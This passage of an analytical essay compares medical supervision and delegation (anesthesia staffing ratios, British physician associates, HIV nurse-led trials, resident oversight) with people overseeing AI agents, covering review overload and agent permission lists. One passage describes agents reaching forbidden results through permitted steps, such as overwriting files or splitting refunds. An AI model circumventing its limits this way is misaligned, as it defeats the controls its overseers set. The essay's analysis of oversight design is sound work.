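Both sides therefore agree on most of the facts. The study is good evidence of how much demand for supervision a hospital must handle at a given ratio, but it does little to show that patients went without care. A hospital that moves from two rooms per anesthesiologist to three must handle much more demand, either by delaying operations or by letting anesthesiologists miss some of the moments they are supposed to attend.

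### Does thin coverage harm patients?

In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) studied outcomes directly, using records of major inpatient surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anesthesiologist was covering on average. They then matched patients by patient characteristics, operation and hospital, which left 578,815 people. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

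| Operations covered, on average | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (baseline) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 |

The rate of harm is 0.69 percentage points higher in the last row than in the first, or about one more patient harmed in every 145. The difference between the first row and the middle row is about one more in every 530. The step from three rooms to four therefore looks worse than the step from two to three. All of these arrangements fall within Medicare's limit.

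Matching can only adjust for differences that the hospitals recorded. A scheduler assigning four rooms to one anesthesiologist will probably pick easy ones, which would hide some of the harm. Thin coverage may be most common on days when the hospital is short of nurses and beds, which would exaggerate the harm. The study measured average coverage over an operation, so it doesn't show whether the harmed patients were those whose critical moments overlapped with someone else's. And because the outcome combines deaths with complications, the figures above don't establish that more patients died. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said that others needed to replicate the findings.

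An older study had more mixed results. Posner and Freund (1999), in *Trends in Quality of Anesthesia Care Associated with Changing Staffing Patterns*, followed a Seattle teaching hospital from 1992 to 1997, while the average number of cases per anesthesiologist ranged from 1.6 to 2.2. Between the least and the most productive months, patient injuries fell from 134 to 38 per 10,000 cases, but critical incidents, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt, rose from 36 to 92. The busier teams may have made more mistakes and caught them in time, or they may just have reported more of them, since the data came from the staff's own reports. The mix of staff also changed. According to APSF (2001), a patient safety foundation, the share of cases with supervised nurse anesthetists doubled from 14 to 28 percent. The hospital's monthly average stayed well below three rooms, so its results don't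 conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding on four rooms.

A more recent study of 15,084 surgical cases, *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time*, found no significant difference in complications or deaths between supervised teams and anesthesiologists working alone. This is mildly reassuring about supervision in general, but the study compared kinds of team rather than numbers of rooms supervised, and it probably had too few cases to detect an effect as small as the one in the table.

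When a surgeon runs two partly overlapping operations, the added risk may fall mainly on high-risk patients. *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* (2019) reports no significant difference in deaths or complications overall, but among high-risk patients, 5.8 percent died when operations overlapped and 4.7 percent when they didn't. If anesthesia works the same way, a single cap for all patients is too loose for the sickest and stricter than necessary for the healthiest.

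### The arithmetic of overlap

A simple model shows why overlap grows so quickly. Suppose that one person supervises *N* agents, and that each agent needs attention a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, the chance that no agent needs attention is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that exactly one does is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), because any of the *N* agents could be that one while the other *N* − 1 carry on. In every remaining case, at least two agents need the supervisor at once. The chance of an overlap is therefore

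1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* − *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

| Share of time each agent needs attention | 4 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 26% | 61% |

When the chances are small, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the overlap, because overlap depends on the number of pairs. Doubling *p* has about the same effect. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to safety, since one supervisor for ten agents that rarely need help is safer than one for four agents that often do.

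The table gives shares of time, whereas Epstein and Dexter counted days with at least one lapse. An overlap of 1.4 percent is only about seven minutes of an eight-hour day, but if we divide the day into 96 five-minute blocks and treat them as independent, the chance of at least one overlap is 74 percent. Someone who supervises four agents should expect overlaps on most days and plan for them.

The model's last column also has a problem that is easy to miss. Twenty agents that each need attention 5 percent of the time would together take up all of one person's time. Even if their requests never overlapped, the supervisor would never get a break. In practice, requests pile up during busy periods, and the supervisor would have no quiet period in which to catch up.

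Shared causes also make overlaps more likely. Suppose four agents each need attention 5 percent of the time, and half of that need comes from events that hit all four at once. For surgeons, the event is the 7:30 start. For AI agents, it might be an expired password, an outage at a service they all use, or an ambiguous instruction sent to all of them. The average workload stays the same, but the chance that at least two need help at once doubles to 2.9 percent. The chance that all four do rises from about one in 160,000 to one in 40. Copies of the same AI model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so treating them as independent may understate the overlap.

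### Staggering, spare supervisors and safe pauses

The operating room figures suggest that the schedule can matter more than the cap. An anesthesiologist with three rooms could start them 22 minutes apart. The last patient would wait about 44 minutes, but no one would go to sleep without the anesthesiologist there. Someone who launches ten AI agents at once and gets ten plans to approve a few minutes later has the same problem, and can also solve it by staggering the starts. Staggering only works for needs that people can predict.

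In a French simulation by Paoletti and Marty, an unassigned "floater" anesthesiologist greatly reduced the risk of a supervision lapse. Epstein and Dexter, who were testing that simulation, extrapolated from it to 24 rooms with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms. Without a floater, the simulation had predicted lapses on about a third of days. With just one floater added to the team of twelve, they estimated lapses on 12 percent of days.

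Sharing supervisors makes shortages less likely, even when nobody hires a spare. Suppose two people work separately, each supervising four agents, at *p* = 5 percent. At any moment, there is a 2.8 percent chance that at least one of them has two or more agents needing help at once. If they cover all eight agents together, the official ratio is still one to four, but they run short only when three or more agents need help at once, which happens 0.6 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that each supervisor understands the other's agents well enough to step in, which takes time to learn. Epstein and Dexter made the same assumption about anesthesiologists, and acknowledged that a stand-in may give worse care to a complicated patient.

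A company could also use AI systems as the spare supervisors, but they may add less than their number suggests. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for pairs of human reviewers.

The effect of an overlap depends on whether the work can wait. A patient who is still awake can wait for the anesthesiologist, which delays the hospital by a few minutes, but a patient whose oxygen is falling needs help immediately. Most of the critical minutes in Philadelphia were planned steps, so much of the apparent danger was really delay, as the ASA argued. The same distinction should apply to AI agents, though this is an inference. An agent that waits for approval before deleting a folder delays its user, but one that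 stops halfway through moving a live database may leave the database unusable. Developers who have agents ask for approval at points where stopping is harmless may be able to safely assign more agents to one person than developers who simply lower the cap.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Software companies have already changed how much AI work each person oversees. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposals to change the code) at one such company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

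The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer's workload probably more than doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
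| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

As the load grew, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the remaining pull requests silently. That fits Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

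He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in fixes after merging. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or perhaps human review had never prevented many reversals. Reversals are also a crude measure, since a flaw can remain in the code for years before anyone notices. The study covered a single company that spent freely on AI tools, with no similar company for comparison, so the researchers describe the changes in review without claiming to have proven that AI caused them.

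Overload is easier to notice in an operating room than in code review. When an anesthesiologist is late, the room stands idle and everyone in it knows why. An overloaded code reviewer can clear the queue by clicking "approve", and the queue figures will still look normal. A cap on the number of agents running at once would prevent delays like the anesthesiologist's but not hasty approvals, because finished work can still be waiting for review long after the agents have stopped. A daily limit on reviews, like the slide limit in cervical screening, would address that problem better.

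A supervisor can estimate *p* from a log of how often the agents ask for help and how long each answer takes. Ten agents that each need three minutes of help an hour give a *p* of 5 percent and an overlap of 8.6 percent. If the supervisor needs another three minutes an hour per agent to remember what it was doing, *p* is 10 percent, the overlap is 26 percent, and the ten agents take up the whole hour. The log should include this catching-up time, and the busiest half hour matters more than the daily average. The log still won't include cases in which an agent should have asked for help and didn't, so by this measure one person could safely run any number of agents that never ask.

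## Task lists and formularies

A supervisor has less to worry about if the delegate only does work that rarely goes wrong. Task lists are meant to ensure this by specifying in advance which work a practitioner may do. They also cause bitter arguments, because a list that protects patients also defines the profession's role.

### Forms of limit

Some lists name what the practitioner may do. South Carolina LLR's *Emergency Medicine Scope of Practice Guidelines*, from the state's licensing department, lists the conditions that a PA in an emergency department will evaluate and manage. The list is generous, and the state expects these PAs to be competent in the first evaluation of every kind of complaint, assuming a physician is nearby and supervising directly.

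Other lists set out what the practitioner may not do. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists published two such lists in draft in November 2026 (Waters, 2026, *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*). Under the drafts, PAs in interventional radiology and cancer care must not assess patients with new symptoms, prescribe, refer patients for imaging, or plan or deliver radiotherapy.

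Lists of permitted tasks and lists of forbidden tasks differ most over tasks nobody thought of. If a hospital buys a new device, a permitted list keeps the PA from using it until someone adds it, while a forbidden list lets the PA use it until someone objects. The permitted list is safer, but somebody has to keep updating it, and people tend to ignore a list that blocks obviously harmless work.

A formulary is a list of permitted drugs. British nurses started with a short one, and since 2006 those with the full prescribing qualification have been able to prescribe almost any licensed medicine within their competence. Doctronic's AI prescribing pilot in Utah also uses a formulary. A formulary limits which drugs can be prescribed but not for which conditions, so it doesn't stop a nurse from prescribing a permitted antibiotic for a viral infection.

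A standing protocol also covers the reason for giving a treatment. LSU Law's *Protocols*, part of a handbook on medical law, distinguishes protocols, which limit what a clinician may decide, from clinical algorithms, which help the clinician decide. A protocol has entry conditions, which are the findings a patient must have before the nurse or PA may give the treatment, and exit conditions, which send the patient to a physician. The handbook's sample record for strep throat notes a sore throat for three days, clear ears and chest, and a red throat. The sample exit conditions require the nurse to refer every patient who has a rash or a heart murmur or who looks seriously ill. Few medical offices use protocols this detailed, because they take a lot of work to write and adapt to a particular practice.

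Finally, the law can let the supervising practice set the scope of work, as most American states do for PAs. The limits can then fit the individual PA, but their quality depends on the supervisor's judgement, and they may change when the PA moves to another clinic.

### The five rights of delegation

American nurses learn a delegation checklist called the "five rights", which appears in joint guidelines from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the American Nurses Association. Suppose a hospital nurse wants a nursing assistant to measure a diabetic patient's blood sugar with a finger prick before lunch.

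- Right task: the hospital lets assistants do finger-prick tests, and the test follows the same steps every time.
- Right circumstance: the patient is stable. If the patient were sweating and confused, the nurse should go in person.
- Right person: this assistant has trained on this meter, and someone has checked the assistant's technique.
- Right directions and communication: the nurse says which patient, when to test, where to write the result, and which readings to report immediately.
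- Right supervision and evaluation: the nurse stays reachable, reads the result and decides about insulin.

Only the first of these is a task list. The finger prick is on the list even when the patient is confused, so a hospital that checked only the list would let the assistant do the test alone. The checklist also divides the work sensibly, because the assistant takes the reading and the nurse interprets it.

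### Britain's dispute over PAs

The National Health Service (NHS) has employed PAs since 2002, and by 2025 it had over 3,500 full-time equivalents. PAs can't prescribe or order X-rays. A 2023 workforce plan called for a fivefold expansion, and hospitals sometimes used PAs to fill gaps in doctors' rotas.

Two deaths strengthened the opposition. Emily Chesterton, 30, died of a blood clot in 2022 after seeing the same PA twice at a general practice. Bindmans' *Annex 2 to Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2025), written for campaigners who wanted tighter limits, cites the coroner's finding that Chesterton would probably have survived if the PA had sent her straight to a hospital emergency unit. Susan Pollitt died in 2023 after an abdominal drain placed by a PA was left in for 21 hours, much too long. The coroner in her case warned that no national framework covered how PAs should be trained, supervised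 and judged competent.

The government asked Gillian Leng, a physician and former head of the body that writes NHS clinical guidelines, to review the profession. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) appeared in July 2025 with 18 recommendations. The most contentious was that PAs should not see "undifferentiated" patients, meaning those with new symptoms that no one has clinically assessed, except within clearly defined national protocols. Leng explained that the safety concerns were almost always about diagnosis and first treatment. Clinicians are most likely to miss an unusual disease at this stage, and a mistake here can misdirect all of the patient's later care.

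Leng also recommended that each PA have a named doctor as line manager, that new PAs spend at least two years in hospitals before moving to general practice, and that "physician associates" become "physician assistants" so that patients stop mistaking them for doctors. Some recommendations would widen the role; for example, PAs might eventually prescribe after further training.

Many doctors wanted a national list of permitted tasks. Leng considered one and decided against it, partly because critics thought it would be unworkable and unenforceable, and because other health professions don't have one. The review offers template job descriptions instead. The template for general practice shows how hard it is to specify what a PA may do. It makes the PA a first point of contact for "suspected minor or common conditions in adults" but also bars the PA from seeing undifferentiated patients. These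 provisions are compatible only if someone has already established that the condition is minor.

The same template has a much better rule, which might have helped Chesterton. If a PA's first consultation doesn't lead to a diagnosis and successful treatment, the patient must see a general practitioner (GP) next time. The patient's return is enough to trigger this exit condition, so the PA doesn't have to recognize that anything is wrong.

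PAs objected strongly, and their union, United Medical Associate Professionals (UMAPs), complained that the government had not properly consulted them or weighed costs against benefits, and that the changes affected existing contracts, according to Healthcare Management's *Union seeks judicial review over Leng Review*. The union also argued that the government was appeasing "activist resident doctors" whose grievances weren't about safety. Leng's findings partly supported this argument. She found that much of the anger came from residents' unhappiness with their own training, and that the evidence didn't establish whether PAs were safe or unsafe in general practice. But a lack of evidence doesn't oblige a health service to carry on as before. In July 2026 the High Court rejected all 19 of the union's grounds without a full hearing, as AusDoc's *Judge rejects claim 'activist doctors' drove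 NHS crackdown on physician assistants* reports.

Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs* reports that a group of anesthetists and Chesterton's parents, who wanted tighter limits, had also lost in court in 2025. The judge held that the General Medical Council, which regulates PAs, had acted rationally in not setting hard limits on their scope, because such limits could stop PAs from doing work they were competent to do.

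### The draft protocol of October 2026

The government accepted all of Leng's recommendations, and NHS England advised employers to withdraw PAs from triage and from seeing undiagnosed patients. The exception depended on national protocols, but SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, pointed out to its members that these didn't exist. The exception therefore covered no patients for more than a year. NHS England (2025) told employers that the coming protocols would set out steps to follow "once a clinical management decision has been made", which would not help a PA who was still working out what was wrong with a patient.

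A draft finally went out for consultation in October 2026. It would let PAs in hospitals assess undiagnosed patients if they worked in a team led by a consultant (a senior specialist) and a doctor made the final diagnosis. In general practice, they could see patients with minor ailments after triage, with a GP reviewing the patient list and staying on site. One supervisor could oversee up to three PAs, and some supervisors could be doctors still in specialty training.

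The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, opposes letting PAs assess any undiagnosed patients and thinks the draft would let the NHS use PAs "dangerously" (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). DAUK (2026), a doctors' campaign group, adds that nobody knows at triage which apparently minor complaints are signs of serious disease. It also objects that the permitted work depends on the named supervisor's confidence in the PA, and that the final document will be only advisory.

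As DAUK describes it, the draft sets conditions for the team around the PA and leaves much of the scope to the supervisor, so it isn't really a protocol in the handbook's sense. This may be the only practical way to write a rule for patients whose problem is unknown, because a protocol applies only once certain findings are established, and someone has to assess these patients to establish them. The doctor's final diagnosis is a safeguard, but a weaker one if the doctor relies on the PA's account and never examines the patient.

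The consultation was still open on December 4, 2026, and the government had refused to name the 84 organizations it had approached, according to *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* (Pye, 2026). A separate consultation in 2026 covered putting the new job title into law. *Paraprofessionals as liminal professionals* (McGivern, 2026) draws on 126 interviews at five hospitals, in which PAs described lasting ambiguity about what they may do and how they are regulated.

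### What the studies of PAs support

In March 2025, the *BMJ* published Trisha Greenhalgh and Martin McKee's rapid systematic review of 29 recent British studies of PAs. The findings supported PAs working under direct supervision (with the supervisor present) on patients who already had a diagnosis. There was too little evidence to support PAs assessing undiagnosed patients under indirect supervision, and Greenhalgh and McKee warned against taking an absence of reported incidents as proof of safety. McKee later signed DAUK's *Physicians standing together* (2026), an open letter against the draft protocol, so he isn't neutral about the policy, but it is easy to confirm that the evidence is thin.

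The main British project in general practice compared just four PAs with GPs, using 932 same-day consultations by the PAs and 1,154 by the GPs. Independent reviewers who read the written records were more likely to judge the PAs' consultations appropriate, but reviewers who compared video recordings rated the GPs' consultations higher. As in chart audit, the written records may not have shown which questions the PAs forgot to ask.

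The main emergency department study followed six PAs and 40 doctors who were in their second year after medical school. Reviewers read 40 records and found the PAs' histories, examinations and treatment plans less appropriate than the doctors', but still acceptable. Leng found no randomized studies.

International reviews are more positive about PAs. *The cost-effectiveness of physician assistants/associates* (van den Brink, Hooker and colleagues, 2021) covered 39 studies. The quality of PAs' care matched that of physicians in 15 and exceeded it in 18. Most of the studies came from North America, and almost half involved five or fewer PAs. *Contribution of physician assistants/associates to secondary care* (Halter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 hospital studies, all observational, and found little or no negative effect on patients' health. In one of those studies, in a New York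 emergency department, a senior physician looked at every cut before deciding whether a PA or another junior clinician could treat it. Good results from such a department are evidence of how PAs do on cases a physician has chosen for them, but not of how well PAs would choose those cases themselves.

### The HIV trials

Better evidence on delegation comes from southern Africa, where millions of people needed HIV treatment and there weren't nearly enough doctors to provide it.

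The CIPRA-SA trial (Sanne et al., 2010) randomly assigned 812 HIV patients at two South African clinics to monitoring by nurses or by doctors. Doctors started the treatment in both groups. Failure meant death, uncontrolled virus, side effects that forced a change of treatment, or dropping out of care. Over about two years, 48 percent of the nurses' patients and 44 percent of the doctors' patients had a failure. Ten of the nurses' patients and eleven of the doctors' patients died.

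This was a non-inferiority trial, meaning the researchers decided beforehand how much worse the nurses could do and still count as an acceptable substitute. They set the margin at a 40 percent higher failure rate. The estimate was 9 percent higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 percent lower to 33 percent higher, so the nurses passed. However, the trial didn't rule out a failure rate a quarter higher.

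The STRETCH trial (Fairall et al., 2012) went further and let nurses prescribe. It randomized 31 clinics in South Africa's Free State province, and nurses at 16 of them could start HIV treatment as well as continue it.

| Patients | Outcome | Nurse-prescribing clinics | Other clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,252 not yet on treatment | Died during the study | 20% | 19% |
| 6,231 already on treatment | Virus suppressed after a year | 71% | 70% |

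Nurse prescribing didn't save lives overall, although the researchers had hoped it would by getting people onto treatment sooner. It also did no detectable harm, and the second result was close enough to count as equivalent.

The nurses in these trials had substantial support as well as permission. In STRETCH, trainers visited the clinics, nurses worked from a detailed guideline that set out when to refer a patient, and doctors kept the complicated cases. The work was also easier to delegate because a blood test had already established the diagnosis, the drugs came in standard combinations, and further blood tests showed whether they were working. If a nurse made a poor choice, the next viral load test would often reveal it while there was still time to change the treatment.

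### Does bounded work transfer more safely?

No trial seems to have given the same workers both bounded, protocol-driven tasks and open-ended diagnosis and compared the results, so the evidence doesn't establish that only the bounded tasks are safe to hand over. The HIV trials are good evidence that one bounded task can be handed over safely. The British PA studies are poor evidence about diagnosis, so they don't show that handing it over causes harm.

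*Nurse management of patients with minor illnesses in general practice* (Shum et al., 2000) reports a trial that complicates this contrast. The trial randomly assigned 1,815 patients who had asked for same-day appointments at five British practices to see either a specially trained nurse or a GP. Health outcomes were similar, and the nurses managed 73 percent of their patients without help from a doctor. These patients were undiagnosed, though most had something trivial.

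However, a trial of that size can't detect the error that Leng was worried about. Suppose that GPs miss a serious disease in one such consultation in 1,000 and nurses miss it in two. With about 900 patients in each group, we would expect roughly one miss by the GPs and two by the nurses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In CIPRA-SA, almost half of the patients had a failure, so 812 patients were enough to be informative.

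Bounded tasks can also go badly wrong. Draining fluid from an abdomen is a well-defined procedure, but Pollitt died because the drain stayed in. A protocol with a removal time and a named person to check it would have addressed that error, whereas it's hard to imagine a protocol that reliably catches every unusual disease. The main advantage of bounded work is probably that people can write down in advance what a mistake would look like.

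### Permission lists for AI agents

Coding agents already commonly have task lists, in which the user sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, must ask about, or may never take. Clinical evidence suggests that sorting by type of action isn't enough, since the same finger prick is safe for one patient but causes a dangerous delay for another. It also seems worth asking whether someone can undo the action, how much damage it could do, and whether anyone has already identified the problem. The table applies these questions to an imaginary company's agent, with permissions inferred from medicine.

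| Task | Can someone undo it? | Plausible harm | Is the problem defined? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices into folders | Yes | Wasted time | Yes | Act alone |
| Refund a duplicate charge under $50 | Usually | Small, unless repeated | Yes | Act alone, up to a daily total |
| Permanently delete a customer's records on request | No | Lost records, perhaps the wrong customer's | Yes | Ask each time |
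| Find out why payments are failing and fix it | Depends on the fix | Large | No | Investigate alone, ask before changing anything |

The last task is comparable to seeing an undiagnosed patient. The suggested permission resembles the British draft protocol, in which the PA assesses the patient and a doctor makes the diagnosis. In both, the person making the decision may see only the evidence that the PA or agent chose to report. Once someone has found the cause, the company can write a protocol. For example, it could let the agent restart the payment service if it stops responding, but require the agent to call an engineer if the service stops again within an hour. Like the rule that a returning patient sees a GP, this exit condition works even if the agent is confidently wrong about the cause.

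An agent can reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. An agent barred from deleting a file may still be able to overwrite it with a blank one, and an agent limited to $50 per refund can issue twenty $50 refunds. This can happen without malice, because an agent trying to finish a job will look for another route when one is blocked.

British PAs do this too. They can't prescribe or order X-rays, so they ask doctors to do it for them. Doctors surveyed by DAUK reported frequent requests like this, and residents told the Leng review they found it difficult to sign prescriptions for patients they hadn't assessed. Every step is allowed, but if the doctor signs without checking, the PA has in effect prescribed the drug. Under NHS guidance summarized by PA-per, employers should set permissions in the electronic record so that staff can't do tasks outside their scope. These controls can stop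 a PA from prescribing directly but not from asking a busy colleague to do it.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that, in a general model of computer permissions, no algorithm can determine for every system whether some sequence of permitted commands could give a user a right that the user shouldn't have. An algorithm can do this for systems in which each command makes only one elementary change to the permissions. The theorem concerns access rights and not every kind of harm, but it's a reason to give agents a few simple tools instead of a general-purpose one, such as a command line, with a long list of exceptions.

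Companies can also limit the result directly. A daily cap on total refunds applies however the agent splits them up, and an agent that works on a copy of the database can't destroy the original. If the agent can ask a person or another agent to act for it, the company should apply the same limits to those requests as to the agent's own actions.

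## Supervisor presence and calls for help

A permitted task can still go wrong partway through, so many rules also specify how near the supervisor must be.

### Levels of presence

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) defines three levels of supervision for US residents in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026). Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is with the resident for the key parts of the patient encounter or monitors the care live from elsewhere. Under indirect supervision, the physician isn't watching or listening but is immediately available to advise or step in. Under oversight, the physician reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents start under direct supervision, and each program must define when a supervisor has to be physically present.

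The federal regulation *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, available on eCFR, sets Medicare's own three levels of supervision for diagnostic tests. Personal supervision requires the physician to be in the room. Direct supervision requires the physician to be in the office suite and immediately available, though for most services the physician can be present by live video, but not by phone. General supervision requires only the physician's overall direction and control, including responsibility for training the staff and maintaining the equipment. The rule exempts tests that physician assistants and nurse practitioners perform themselves within state law.

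The word "direct" is confusing because a physician down the hall supervises directly under Medicare's rule but only indirectly under ACGME's. The table shows how one procedure, an exercise stress test, would be supervised at each of the six levels. In this test, a patient walks on a treadmill while a machine records the heart's rhythm. A real clinic couldn't choose freely among the levels, because Medicare sets a minimum for each test.

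| Level | Where the physician is | If the heart rhythm becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Personal (Medicare) | In the room throughout | The physician can see it and stop the test |
| Direct (ACGME) | In the room for the key parts, or monitoring live | The physician can see it, if it happens during a key part |
| Direct (Medicare) | In the office suite, or available by live video | Someone has to call, and help is close |
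| Indirect (ACGME) | Not watching, but immediately available | The resident has to call |
| General (Medicare) | Possibly elsewhere | The staff have to cope until help comes |
| Oversight (ACGME) | Reviewing the test afterwards | The physician finds out later |

In the first two rows, the physician may notice a problem that the person running the test has missed. In the next three, help comes only if that person recognizes the danger and calls.

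### Two trials of closer supervision

In 2018 Finn and colleagues published a randomized trial of supervision on the general medical wards of a Boston teaching hospital, where teams of residents saw their patients each morning. Under standard supervision, according to PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019), an attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for the patients) joined the team to see new admissions and discussed the other patients with it later in the day. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the team to see every patient. Over nine months, 22 attendings each worked under both arrangements in random order, so the comparison didn't depend on which attendings were better doctors. The analysis covered 1,259 patients.

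| | Standard supervision | Increased supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time interns (first-year residents) spoke on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

The difference in errors was not statistically significant, and deaths, transfers to intensive care and lengths of stay were similar. But the trial was too small to show that closer supervision doesn't work. *No reduction in medical errors with increased direct supervision of resident teams*, a Canadian Medical Association review for its members, gives a relative risk of 0.85 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with anything from 36 percent fewer errors to 9 percent more. Judging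 by the width of that interval, the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true 15 percent reduction. It would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if closer supervision prevented about a third of all errors.

A 15 percent reduction in errors would be worthwhile. On a ward with 20 patients, it would mean about one fewer error every three days. The review's conclusion, that the "jury is still out", is a better summary than its title.

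*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested presence more directly. The trial ran for a year in a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, where three residents covered each night. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a physician who specializes in intensive care) also worked in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the residents could phone the daytime intensivists at home.

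The 1,598 patients left the unit at almost the same rate under both arrangements. The ratio of discharge rates was 0.98, and the trial had an 86 percent chance of detecting a ratio of 1.2. Nineteen percent of patients died in the unit when an intensivist was there on their first night, and 18 percent when one wasn't. Having an intensivist there made no significant difference for patients who arrived at night, for the sickest patients, or in the summer months when the residents were newest.

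This is stronger evidence than the Boston trial, although it comes from a single well-staffed unit. The confidence interval for deaths makes a reduction of more than 10 percent unlikely, but a 10 percent reduction would still save about one life for every 56 patients, which most hospitals would pay for.

### Where a second physician helped

Other research is more favorable to supervision. In *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017) started from earlier evidence that supervision improves patient safety and asked whether it also improves other aspects of care. The two trials don't contradict that evidence, since they tested whether adding more supervision would help patients whose care already had a good deal of it.

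The effect of adding supervision seems to depend on how much there already is. Kerlin and colleagues describe an earlier observational study of 49 intensive care units. In the 22 where intensivists didn't routinely look after patients during the day, units with an intensivist at night had lower death rates. In the 27 with strong daytime staffing, having an intensivist at night was not associated with lower death rates.

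Emergency departments show a similar pattern. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* examined how long residents at three Taiwanese hospitals worked independently on a patient's care. Patients whose resident worked independently for more than two hours had higher odds of returning within 72 hours, and their care cost more. Patients whose resident worked independently for 30 minutes to two hours did no worse than those whose resident did so for less than 30 minutes. A busy shift could both lengthen the independent time and worsen the outcome, so the longer time itself may not be the cause.

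A French randomized trial gives the best evidence that a second opinion can prevent errors. Its protocol, *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*, explains that in the researchers' earlier study, the only factor that protected patients was the involvement of more than one physician. In the trial, which Freund and colleagues published in 2018, physicians in six emergency departments paired up three times a day to briefly describe their current patients and comment on each other's. A harmful error or near miss affected 54 of 840 patients with cross-checks and 90 of 840 without them. Near misses clearly fell, but the fall in serious harm was small enough to be due to chance.

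The French physicians were checking colleagues' work, not supervising trainees, so the trial doesn't directly test supervision. Its most useful feature is that the conversations happened on a schedule, so nobody had to feel uncertain, or admit to it, before getting a second opinion.

### Why more presence may add little

In the Pennsylvania trial, residents had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a senior physician within an hour, in person or by phone, whether the intensivist was in the unit or at home. Intensivists at home received a median of two calls a night, and the senior trainees on call with them received two more. The trial therefore compared having an intensivist in the unit with having one at home whom residents already phoned regularly.

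Serious outcomes may also be too rare, or too hard to change, for a trial to detect a benefit. If a night intensivist saved one patient in 100, reducing deaths from 18 percent to 17 percent, a trial would need about 22,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling both groups would take 28 years at the Pennsylvania unit's rate of admission.

Death rates can also miss real changes in care. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* studied 3,553 patients who died after treatment in units with strong daytime staffing. In units that also had intensivists at night, patients died 2.5 days sooner on average and were less likely to die during the night, possibly because specialists talked to families earlier about stopping futile treatment. Many families would consider those earlier conversations better care, but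 a comparison of death rates would show no benefit.

Trainees may check their own work less carefully when a supervisor is present. Suppose a resident working alone catches 80 percent of errors and misses 20 percent. Adding an attending who catches half of the missed errors should reduce the share that get through to 10 percent. But if the resident relaxes and catches only 60 percent, 40 percent reach the attending, who misses half of them. Then 20 percent still get through, and patients are no safer than they were with the resident alone.

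Neither trial measured whether residents checked less carefully, but in Boston, interns spoke for nine minutes less on rounds of the same length. *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* notes that heavy oversight can stop trainees from raising concerns, while too little can leave them feeling abandoned. If an intern notices something odd about a patient and keeps quiet, the attending misses that information.

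### Why residents don't call

When the supervisor isn't watching, a resident has to recognize the need for help and then be willing to ask. Recognizing the need takes skill. The AMA's *What does it mean to be supervised?* cites an ethics report that gives physicians at every career stage a duty to recognize when they can't provide appropriate care. Beginners will probably find this hardest, because suspecting a rare disease takes some of the same knowledge as treating it.

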